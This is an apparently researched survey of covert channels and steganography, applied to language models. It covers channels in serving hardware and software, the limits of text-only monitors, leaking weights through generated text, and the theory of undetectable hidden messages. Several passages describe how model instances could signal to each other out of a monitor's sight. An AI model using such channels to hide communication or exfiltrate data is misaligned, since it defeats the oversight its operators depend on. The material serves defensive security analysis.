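# Unintended information channels in neural networks and hidden signalling between AI models

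## Covert channels, and what a monitor of a neural network can see

A covert channel is a path that a sender deliberately uses to pass information to a receiver, although the system was not designed for them to communicate that way or its rules forbid it. Computer security researchers have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, mostly on machines that run several people's programs. These channels are now relevant to neural networks too, because companies run large language models on shared hardware, for many users at once and often with confidential data in the input. The companies check these models mostly by reading their output.

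The standard starting point is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs a program belonging to someone else, a "service", and has to give it confidential data to get any use out of it. The operating system can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service may still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer can detect the first failure from the wrong output, but the second will generally leave no sign. Lampson named the task of preventing that leak the confinement problem.

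The bill is hard to secure because the service's owner is entitled to a copy. A service that sets the amount can make it depend on the customer's data, and the owner can then recover some of that data from the amount. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 possibilities.

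Lampson listed six other ways the service could leak information: its own memory of earlier calls, permanent files, temporary files, messages to another program, the locks that stop two programs from using one file at the same time, and the load it puts on the machine. If the service shifts between heavy computing and heavy disk use, it changes how fast other programs run, and a program that its owner is running at the same time can detect the change. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory offers ways to send a message through it reliably, however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

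Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed instead that any untrusted program that a confined program calls be confined too, that the operating system be trustworthy, and that the customer determine everything the service feeds into the bill or the load. For the bill, this could work like a purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job. For the load, the operating system would have to slow the service down or add spurious disk traffic. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage but limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible, but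 conceded that nobody was likely to find a rigorous method of identifying all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Intent and carrier

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel that the service misuses. He reserved "covert" for paths that were not meant to carry information at all, such as the system load. Later writers have used the term more loosely. For example, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells the story with the bill as the covert channel.

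The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) supports the wider usage. This US government guide for vendors and evaluators of secure computers collects four older definitions and then favours one based on policy. Communication between two parties is covert if and only if the system's mandatory security policy forbids them to communicate. The same path can therefore be covert on one machine and ordinary on another. Any signal between two users is covert if the policy separates them completely, but a signal from lower to higher clearance may be permitted if the policy lets messages flow that way. The guide adds that a covert channel can do harm without leaking a secret. For example, an outsider might use one to steer a compromised accounts program that prints cheques.

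The term "covert channel" is easy to confuse with several related terms. They differ in whether the sender intends the signal and whether the carrier is itself a message that the parties are allowed to exchange.

Covert channels differ from side channels in intent. *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (Szefer, 2018) describes covert channels in processor hardware, where one program manipulates the state of the machine and a cooperating program reads the messages from it. A side channel instead leaks information from a victim that did not intend to send it. For instance, some encryption programs execute different instructions depending on the bits of the secret key, and some instructions take longer than others, so an attacker who times many runs may learn part of the key. The physical path can be identical in the two cases, so a measured side channel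 is also a candidate covert channel if the sending program can control what leaks.

Steganography puts the signal inside a permitted message. According to Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999) in *Information Hiding*, encryption protects what a message says, while steganography conceals that there is a message. An opponent therefore succeeds by detecting the hidden communication, even without reading it. They describe a First World War cablegram that read "Father is dead". A censor changed "dead" to "deceased", and the reply asked whether Father was dead or deceased. The rewording broke the signal and exposed the correspondents, although the censor had decoded nothing. They put covert channels and steganography on separate branches of their classification, but the two overlap under the policy-based definition, since a message hidden in an innocent letter is covert whenever the policy forbids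 the two people to exchange it.

The subliminal channel is a stricter case. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented it in 1983 as the prisoners' problem, a story that the literature on AI collusion still uses. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden's agents carry their messages. The warden allows the exchange because he hopes to trick one prisoner into accepting a forged message as genuine, but he insists on being able to read everything. The prisoners expect a forgery, so they insist on a way to authenticate what they receive. The warden agrees, and the prisoners hide their signal in the authentication.

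The prison stands in for arms control. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the idea to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which a "host" passes on messages between a transmitter and a receiver. The host must be able to read the messages to check that they contain nothing extra, but must not be able to forge them. Suppose a message has some open content and *r* further bits that prove it genuine. Simmons showed that the sender can use *l* of those bits (*l* < *r*) to send the receiver a private message. This leaves the open content unchanged but reduces the protection against forgery to *r* − *l* bits. With *r* = 16 and *l* = 4, a forger's chance of guessing an acceptable message rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 4,096.

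The host can decrypt everything and will find exactly the message he expected. The sender conveys the hidden information by choosing among several equally valid encrypted forms of that message. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be as hard as breaking the cipher. He called it "subliminal" because it is in plain view but escapes detection.

| Term | Does the sender intend the signal? | Is the carrier a permitted message? | Example |
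|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel, in Lampson's narrow sense | Yes | No | The load a program puts on a shared machine |
| Side channel | No | Usually not | The time an encryption program takes |
| Steganography | Yes | Yes | A code word in a family telegram |
| Subliminal channel | Yes | Yes, and the monitor can check all of its open content | The choice among valid encrypted forms of one message |

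### Storage and timing

Engineers also sort channels by mechanism. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored state that another can observe. For example, a tenant can pass information to any neighbour who walks past by moving a flowerpot on a shared landing. In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and another measures it. For example, running a bath upstairs makes a kettle downstairs fill more slowly, and a neighbour can time the difference.

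The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both kinds of channel. A *covert storage channel* requires only that one party write to a storage location "directly or indirectly" and that another later read it, also directly or indirectly. The indirect cases are the ones designers miss. The 1993 guide gives an example from UNIX, where the operating system refuses to delete a folder that is not empty. A user without permission to look inside can try to delete the folder and learn from the refusal that it contains something. Removing that channel would mean changing a convention that other people's programs may depend on. In a *covert timing channel*, as NIST defines it, one party varies its own use of a resource to change the response time that another party observes.

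According to the guide, storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory. A timing channel also changes some stored state, if only briefly. Replacing its clock with a stored marker turns it into a storage channel, and the reverse swap turns a storage channel into a timing channel. In practice, the clock matters a good deal because a receiver that cannot measure time cannot use a timing channel.

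According to Szefer, most of these channels arise in modern processors because programs share hardware and some operations run faster than others. Memory caches have both features. Data in the closest cache arrive within one or two processor cycles, while data in main memory take hundreds, and programs push one another's data out of the shared cache levels. A program can therefore infer what the other programs have been doing by timing its own memory accesses. Designers have kept these features because they make computers fast and cheap. Szefer found that nearly all the defences researchers had proposed by 2018 remained academic proposals, partly because the thorough ones slow the processor down. Language model services have the same two features in the software that serves the model.

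### How a language model runs

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent system, though he expected the protocol to delay harm at best. His later essay *The AI containment problem* restates Lampson's rules and describes a covert channel in which an AI signals through the processor's cooling fan. For current language models, the more relevant side effects come from ordinary text generation.

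A language model works on **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Its **weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the model runs. To produce text, the network combines the tokens so far with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate numbers are the **activations**. The final output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a model "reasons" in writing before it answers, it produces the reasoning in the same way. Each running copy is a **model instance**, and thousands of instances may share identical weights.

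Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many inputs together, so a service collects requests, often from different users, into a **batch**. The size of the batch can slightly change the result for each input, even though the results are mathematically independent of one another. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can round to a slightly different total, and changing the batch size can change the order.

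Every new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the software keeps the earlier tokens' intermediate results in a **key-value cache** instead of recomputing them each time. If a later request begins with the same text, a service may reuse the stored results and respond sooner. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes how serving systems now store these results, schedule them, move them between machines and reuse them; one system, DistServe, processes the input and generates the output on different processors. Some designs let one model instance pass its cache to another in place of a written message.

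In a **mixture of experts**, parts of the network have many parallel versions, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation because most of the network is not used for any one token. All tokens in a batch share the same set of experts.

**Quantization** stores a network's numbers at lower precision. A common method stores each number as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale that the whole group shares. Suppose the largest number in a group is 1.27 and the format allows whole numbers up to 127. The scale is then 0.01, and a value of 0.4137 is stored as 41, which stands for 0.41. If the largest number were 12.7, the scale would be 0.1, and the same value would be stored as 4, which stands for 0.4. One large value therefore changes how precisely the other numbers in its group are stored. When software quantizes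 activations as it runs and a group spans several users' inputs, a large value from one user's input can change the precision of another user's values.

### What monitors inspect

The textbook *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives an example in which Alice phones Bob at midnight and hangs up as soon as he answers. They have agreed beforehand that this means Bob should leave the front door open. A wiretapper listening for speech on the line would hear none from Alice.

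Monitors of AI systems, which may be people, programs or other models, mostly read what a model writes. Schroeder de Witt's survey of monitoring research describes work that looks for bad reasoning, hidden objectives and broken rules in a model's outputs and written reasoning. When a model acts as an agent, monitors also check the commands it runs, the files it changes and the outside services it calls. Some developers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular property from the network's activations. Probes require access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of a commercial service do not have.

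Monitors usually don't see response times, cache contents, rounding differences or the router's choices. Operators may log some of these to manage speed and cost, but a monitor that is itself a language model typically receives only text. This is partly because of the volume of data. A model with 60 expert layers that uses eight experts in each would generate 480 routing choices for every token, none of them meaningful to a human reader. Monitoring is harder still when instances pass caches directly to each other, because there is no written message to read. *When Latent Agents Lie* argues that this opacity makes such links a security problem in their own right.

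An agent can still leak information when its output is tightly controlled. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that confines AI agents, bans raw data streams and lists the channels that remain: the interval between an agent's calls to outside services, the length of its legitimate outputs, whether it makes a call at all, and its choice among several acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings. A monitor that checks only text will miss the intervals, and it may miss a message hidden in the choice of phrasing even though it sees every word, much as the warden did when he read the prisoners' messages. Schroeder de Witt points out that Lampson's remedy for leaks through the bill fails when the customer can tell only that the sum is roughly plausible and cannot compute it herself. Anyone who reviews a model's free-form answer is usually in the same position, and learned agents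 that can choose what to leak make the problem worse.

An unwatched side effect is a working channel only if the sender can influence it and the receiver can observe it. A model instance that can only emit tokens has no clock and cannot inspect the cache or the router. An agent that can run code may be able to measure timing, and any outside user with a timing program can too. A receiver that sees only text can use a rounding difference deep in the network only if the difference grows large enough to change a token.

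## Finding channels and estimating their capacity

Security analysts find covert channels by listing every place where one party can affect what another observes. They then estimate how much information each channel could carry, and decide whether to close it, slow it down or leave it alone. The main methods come from US work on military computers that held data of several classification levels. The typical threat was a Trojan horse, a program that does useful work for a user with security clearance while secretly signalling what it reads to someone without clearance.

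### The shared resource matrix

Early searches for channels relied mostly on the analyst's ingenuity. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a table that an analyst can fill in from an English description, a formal specification or the program code.

The analyst starts with the shared resources, meaning anything that more than one running program can read or change. Each resource is split into attributes because two programs may have access to different attributes of the same resource. For example, one may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The attributes form the rows of the table, and the system's basic operations form the columns. In each cell the analyst writes R if the operation references (reads) the attribute and M if it modifies it.

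Suppose two users, High and Low, share a disk. High has a confidential document that Low must learn nothing about. The system displays a notice when the disk is nearly full.

| Attribute | Save document (High) | Update notice (system) | View notice (Low) | Change screen colours (Low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High's document | R | (R) | (R) | |
| Free disk space | R, M | R | (R) | |
| Disk notice | | M | R | |
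| Low's screen colours | | | | R, M |

The entries without brackets come directly from the description of each operation. According to those entries alone, Low reads nothing of High's. The bracketed entries come from the next step, the transitive closure, which adds indirect reading. Low views the notice, which the system sets by checking the free space, so Low indirectly reads the free space. High's saving changes the free space by an amount that depends on the document, so Low also indirectly reads something about the document. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear.

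Next the analyst looks at each row that contains both an R and an M. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, following Kemmerer, labels each candidate L if the two parties may legally communicate that way, N if nobody could gain useful information from it, S if the sender and receiver are the same, and P if it is a potential channel. Low's screen colours get an S and the free space gets a P.

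A potential storage channel is real if both parties have access to the same attribute, the sender can force it to change, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. For a timing channel, both parties also need a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits. The synchronization condition is the hardest to check. Kemmerer wrote that finding a workable scenario takes imagination and insight into the system, and claimed only that the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel.

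The matrix is less suited to timing channels, because it records what an operation touches and not how long it takes. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, *Detecting Covert Channels*, describe it as a method for storage channels only. But Kemmerer applied it to timing channels too, reasoning that any two programs on one processor share at least one attribute, the processor's response time.

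The result also depends heavily on the description the analyst starts from. The National Computer Security Center compares two analyses of three internal variables in Secure Xenix, a version of the UNIX operating system. One analysis used only the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code. The matrix built from the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Working through the source code by hand is more thorough but slow. A similar analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

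Automated tools can raise false alarms. Some trace how information flows from one variable to another and flag every flow they cannot prove legal. One such tool left 68 flows unproven in the SCOMP system, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it would mean for no information to pass at all, instead of working from a list of resources. According to *Noninterference*, lecture notes from Purdue University, their paper separates the model of a system, which describes what the system does, from the security policy, which sets out what it must satisfy. Noninterference is such a policy.

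The definition treats the computer as a machine that receives inputs from several users and returns an output to whoever made the latest request. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from user Y, and let Y(*w*) be the output that Y then receives. Let *w*/X be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible *w*,

Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X).

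In other words, Y sees exactly what Y would have seen if X had never touched the machine. The shared disk fails this test. If High saves a large document and Low then views the notice, Low may see a warning that would not be there if High had done nothing. One such sequence of actions is enough to show interference, but a proof of noninterference has to cover every sequence, including long ones, because the machine might store X's input and reveal it to Y much later.

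Goguen and Meseguer made such proofs easier in 1984 with their "unwinding theorem". It groups the machine's internal states that Y cannot tell apart, now or after any further inputs. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X keeps the machine in the same group. The analyst can then check one step at a time instead of whole histories.

Even so, the National Computer Security Center wrote in its 1993 guide that the analysis needs a formal specification, or possibly source code, and that no automated tools could yet handle systems of significant size. The analysis worked best on components that keep programs apart. A proof is likely to fail for the core of an operating system, which has many shared variables. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared the strengths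 and weaknesses of the two methods. According to the 1993 guide, verification of this kind showed that a real operating system did not quite achieve noninterference.

Moskowitz and Kang, both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, concluded in *Covert Channels* (1994) that many practical high-security systems can never be completely free of covert channels. In their example, a highly classified payroll program reads employees' weekly hours from a record with a low classification. The low-level software must not reset the hours until payroll has read them, so it waits for an acknowledgement. But payroll can vary how long it takes to reply, which creates a timing channel. Removing the acknowledgement closes the channel, but then the low-level software can't tell whether payroll has received the hours, and may delete them before employees have been paid.

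### Bits per use

A system either has noninterference or lacks it, so a leak of one bit a year violates it just as a leak of a million bits a second does. To compare leaks, analysts use information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

Let X now stand for the signal that the sender puts in and Y for what the receiver gets out. The entropy of X measures how uncertain the signal is before it arrives:

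H(X) = −Σ P(*x*) log₂ P(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which is the amount that actually gets through:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The sender cannot control the noise but can choose how often to use each signal. The capacity C is therefore the largest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can achieve: C = max I(X; Y). Shannon proved that, with a suitable code, the sender can transmit information at any rate below capacity with as low an error rate as desired.

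The simplest noisy example is the binary symmetric channel. The sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the wrong one with probability *p*. The best the sender can do is use both signals equally often, so H(X) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is that of a coin that lands on "error" with probability *p*, which gives

C = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

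With 10% errors, H(*p*) is about 0.47, so each use carries about 0.53 bit. If the parties can use the channel twice a second, its capacity is about 1.06 bits per second.

Suppose a defender now adds noise by reversing a quarter of the signals at random. The error rate rises to 30%, because three quarters of the original errors remain (7.5%) and a quarter of the correct signals become wrong (22.5%). The capacity falls by 78%, to about 0.24 bits per second, which still allows about 20,500 bits a day.

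| Error rate | Bits per use | Bits per second, at two uses a second | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 172,800 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 1.06 | about 91,800 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.24 | about 20,500 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 0.014 | about 1,250 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channel's capacity is zero only when the error rate is exactly 50%, because the output is then independent of the input. At 45%, each received bit is only slightly more reliable than a guess, but a sender could still transmit more than a thousand bits a day.

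Real defences have had similar effects. A National Computer Security Center guide cites an analysis in which extra programs altered the shared variables at random. This cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, but slowed the machine somewhat. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clock that programs can see, slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. Noise can sometimes be added with almost no drawback. Many systems numbered new processes consecutively, so one program could tell from a gap in the numbers that another had started a process. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and the guide reports that assigning the numbers at random can make its capacity negligible.

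### Bits per second

Multiplying bits per use by uses per second gives a channel's capacity only if every signal takes the same time. In a timing channel, the signals differ in how long they take, and a sender who wants speed will favour the short ones.

Take a channel without noise that has two signals, one lasting one unit of time and the other two. Each use can carry at most one bit, when the sender uses both signals equally often. The average signal then lasts 1.5 units, which gives 0.67 bit per unit. However, the sender can do slightly better by using the short signal more often. Moskowitz and Kang give the general formula for a noiseless timing channel:

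C = max H(X) / E(T),

where E(T) is the average duration of a signal. Here the maximum occurs when the sender uses the short signal about 62% of the time. Each signal then carries only 0.96 bit but lasts 1.38 units on average, and the capacity is 0.69 bit per unit.

Counting messages leads to the same answer. Let N(*t*) be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* units. Every message begins with either the short signal or the long one, so

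N(*t*) = N(*t* − 1) + N(*t* − 2).

This produces the Fibonacci numbers: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Each extra unit of time multiplies them by a factor that approaches 1.618, and log₂ 1.618 is 0.69. In general, the capacity of a noiseless channel is the limit of log₂ N(*t*) / *t* as *t* grows.

The National Computer Security Center recommended this counting method, which Jonathan Millen had adapted to covert channels, and applied it to two storage channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. Storage channels also need the method when their operations take different amounts of time. A channel that used the system's table of open files had a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. A channel that used the system's refusal to delete a non-empty folder had a capacity of only about 0.5 bits per second, because the operations it relies on are slow.

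A simpler formula, which assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often, gave similar results in both cases. But it can underestimate capacity once a defender adds delays, because the sender can adapt by using the slow signal less. If the defender stretches the long signal in the example above from two units to ten, the formula gives 0.18 bit per unit, while the true capacity is 0.26.

All these figures are meant as upper limits. The guide tells analysts to assume no noise, no other users on the machine, and no time lost to synchronizing the sender and receiver. The actual rate may be much lower on a busy machine, but a defender cannot count on the machine being busy.

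### The official limits

The US Department of Defense set numerical limits for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the standard it used to grade computer security. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls any rate above 100 bits per second high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and calling a computer secure did not seem appropriate if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display them.

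The criteria treat channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because many slow channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design and removing them would slow the machine for its legitimate users. Where possible, the system should still be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bit per second, so that administrators can detect and deal with a serious leak.

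The National Computer Security Center points out that an auditor generally cannot tell from a log what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first, and often cannot distinguish a covert signal from innocent use of the same operation. Logging is impractical for some timing channels, such as those that arise when processors compete for access to memory.

The center's 1993 guide, or *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, repeats the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second but concedes that no specific policy justifies them. They rest only on the cost of defences and the comparison with old terminals. It argues that the right limit depends on what the machine is protecting, and illustrates this with two cases:

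- A system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and an audit would very probably notice so long an operation. The guide considers this channel tolerable, although it is 10,000 times faster than the 1985 limit.
- A system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bit per second, which the 1985 criteria would accept, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Here the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bit per second.

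The same reasoning applies to language models. At 1 bit per second, a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, whereas a 64-bit key would take about a minute.

The limits also apply to each channel separately. If a sender can use several channels at once, the channels' rates roughly add up, but the criteria did not require analysts to account for this.

### Short messages

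Capacity is a long-run average, so it can fail to reveal the leak of a short secret such as an encryption key. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that slows down as the parties use it. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on, so *n* bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The capacity is the limit of *n* / (2ⁿ − 1) as *n* grows, which is zero, yet the channel delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. They also describe a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but it can leak a whole 64-bit key in that first tick.

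They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how much covert communication a system can tolerate, given factors such as how long the sensitive message is and how accurately it arrives. The 1993 guide similarly warns about "transient" channels, which pass a fixed amount of data and then disappear. Ordinary capacity calculations do not cover these channels, but they are a threat if the amount of data is large.

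*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes two kinds of system. Leaking a small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise a "fixed-source" system, while a "continuous-source" system is compromised only if information keeps leaking at a high enough rate. Shannon capacity suits continuous-source systems. A password store is a fixed-source system, and so is a pair of model instances that need only agree on when to act, since a single bit can be enough for that.

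### How much generated text can hide

Entropy limits how much hidden information a language model's text can carry. The entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token measures how uncertain that token is. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies at each token, averaged over possible responses.

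If a hidden message must be undetectable even to a monitor who knows the model's exact probabilities, a response can hide, on average, at most as many bits as its entropy. Responses that carry messages must occur exactly as often as they would otherwise, so their entropy cannot change. The receiver has only the text, and perhaps a key agreed in advance, and cannot learn more bits from the text than its entropy. For example, if a 500-token answer has an average of 1 bit of entropy per token, it can hide at most 500 bits on average, or about 62 characters at eight bits each.

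Known methods come close to this limit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that steganography with language models can hide almost as many bits as the response's entropy, provided the text reaches the receiver unchanged. Watermarks, which developers design to survive editing, carry far less information. Even the most efficient schemes embed about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy.

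Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and smuggles out the weights in the model's answers to users. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day would take about one day, or more than 200 days if a separate server checks the outputs by re-running the model. The one-day figure assumes the attacker can use all of the traffic, but the entropy limit allows less if the messages must be undetectable. If a token takes up four bytes (32 bits) and has 1 bit of entropy, undetectable messages could use only one thirty-second of the traffic, and the theft would take about a month even without the check.

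The limit holds only against a monitor who knows the model's output probabilities. A monitor who only judges whether the text reads naturally will accept many responses that the model would rarely have produced, so the sender can hide more information. If the text didn't need to look natural at all, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 16.6 bits.

The limit also does not show that a model could use this capacity by itself. The attacker in Rinberg and colleagues' work controls the software that draws each token, whereas a model controls only the probabilities. To send a chosen message, the model would have to shift the probabilities towards particular tokens, and a monitor with a trusted copy of the original model could in principle detect the shift.

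### From fixed programs to learned models

Much of the software around a language model is ordinary code, so the older methods still apply to it. Engineers can list the caches, queues and batches, mark which requests change them and which can reveal the change, and calculate an upper limit on each channel's capacity. This limit assumes the best possible sender and receiver, so it holds regardless of what the model has learned. The main adjustment needed is for parallel hardware, because Kemmerer assumed a single processor with one program active at a time, whereas a graphics processor works on a whole batch at once.

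The model itself is harder to analyse. Filling in the matrix requires knowing what each operation reads and changes. An engineer can write this down for an operation such as "save document". A language model's only complete description is its weights, and researchers cannot yet work out from those billions of numbers which details of a confidential document will affect which features of an answer. In principle, every input token can influence every later output token. A matrix based on this would have an R in almost every cell and would rule nothing out. The Secure Xenix result is discouraging, because those analysts had a full set of manuals and still missed up to half of the relevant operations.

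Noninterference has the same difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can test them all. The unwinding theorem avoids this enumeration for an ordinary program, but it requires a specification of the program's states and how each input changes them. The 1982 definition also compares single outputs, whereas a model that samples randomly may answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester therefore has to compare probabilities over many runs and can easily miss a small difference.

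Capacity estimates for a fixed program also start from a known list of signals and a stable error rate for each. A model might signal through its choice of words, the length of its answer or the order of its points, and the error rates would vary with the prompt and change whenever the developer retrained the model. Testers can try particular signals and measure how much gets through, but this gives only a minimum for the capacity, since a better code might carry more. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) measures how much hidden information survives when an agent's messages are filtered. It runs fifteen known hiding methods and calculates the mutual information between the bits that went in and the bits that came out. A result of zero means that those methods failed, but it puts no upper limit on how much a model could send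 with a method the testers did not think of.

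## Theoretical limits on detecting hidden messages and bounding their harm

An overseer who cannot close a covert channel can try to detect the messages in it, or slow it so that little information gets out. Both approaches have theoretical limits. Some hidden messages cannot be detected from the text alone, and a very slow channel can still leak a very damaging fact.

### Detection as a statistical test

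The warden in Simmons's prison story has to decide whether each letter is innocent. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this decision as a statistical test between two explanations: either the sender wrote ordinary text, or the text carries a hidden message. Let P_C(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary text is *x*, and P_S(*x*) the probability that a message-carrying text is *x*. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

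D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(*x*) log₂ [P_C(*x*) / P_S(*x*)].

A system is "ε-secure" if this quantity is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the quantity is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The warden then learns nothing from reading the text and can only guess. Relative entropy is a rough statistical distance but not a true one, because its value can change when P_C and P_S are swapped.

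The definition limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). Suppose a certain word appears in 50% of ordinary letters and 60% of message-carrying ones, and the letters are otherwise alike. The relative entropy is then about 0.03 bit, so this warden misses at least 98% of the hidden messages if he judges each letter separately. Cleverer analysis of the same letter can't lower this bound, since processing a text cannot increase the relative entropy.

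The warden can detect messages more reliably if he has more letters. In 1,000 independent letters, he would expect to see the word about 500 times if they are ordinary and about 600 times if they carry messages. If he uses 550 as the threshold, he will be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, whether or not the letters carry messages. Cachin showed that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's chance of missing the messages falls exponentially with the number of independent letters, at a rate set by the relative entropy. A sender who needs only one short message can therefore imitate ordinary text less closely than a sender who writes every day, for the same risk of detection.

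Cachin also warned that the result depends on how accurately ordinary text is modelled. Perfectly encrypted text looks like random bits, so it would count as perfectly secure steganography if prisoners normally exchanged random bits, but no real warden would allow that. An overseer of a language model may know P_C exactly if she has a trusted copy of the model and knows the prompt and settings, but she has no such reference if training may already have taught the model to hide information.

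### What a warden with limited time cannot detect

Cachin's limits hold even for a warden with unlimited computing power. Real wardens have less, which makes the sender's task easier. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that undetectable steganography exists if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

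Undetectability is defined by a test in which a warden receives either ordinary texts or texts with hidden messages and guesses which they are. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hidden message" in the two cases. The system is undetectable, or secure, if every warden with realistic computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the length *k* of the secret key grows.

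In the 2009 journal version of their definition, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford let the warden know the hiding method, the history of the conversation and the probability of every ordinary message. They also let him choose the secret that the sender has to hide. The only things he doesn't know are the key and whether the sender is hiding anything.

The theorem relies on several further assumptions:

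- The sender and receiver share a secret key and both know the history of their communication.
- The sender can draw perfect samples of ordinary communication, returning to the same point in the conversation as often as necessary to draw another.
- Ordinary communication stays unpredictable enough. The measure here is min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest message: if that message has a probability of 1/8, the min-entropy is 3 bits.
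- The warden reads the messages but does not change them.

Hopper and colleagues called the sampling assumption the weakest point of their work. A person who rewrites the same letter from scratch several times will not produce independent versions, and a real warden could exploit that. The software that runs a language model comes much closer to meeting the assumption, because it can return to the same point in a text and sample again.

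According to Schroeder de Witt, later work lets two parties hide messages without agreeing on a secret key in advance, if their messages have enough entropy. An active warden, who rewrites messages, is harder to defeat. Hopper and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for this case, but only with a limit on how much the warden may change. Schroeder de Witt found that the newer schemes are guaranteed to withstand simple kinds of noise at most, not a monitor that deliberately alters the text.

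The 2009 paper also claimed the converse, that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) showed in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* that this is false in general. The usual argument was that anyone who can hide messages can also encrypt them, and encryption requires one-way functions, so steganography must too. But an encryption system built this way would need its own supply of ordinary messages, such as natural photographs, and there may be no efficient program that produces them.

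There are also limits on how much a sender can hide. Hopper and colleagues studied general-purpose schemes, which have to work for any kind of communication. Such a scheme can hide no more bits in a block of text than the block's min-entropy or the base-2 logarithm of the number of samples the sender draws, whichever is smaller. Hiding 20 bits in one block would therefore take about a million samples.

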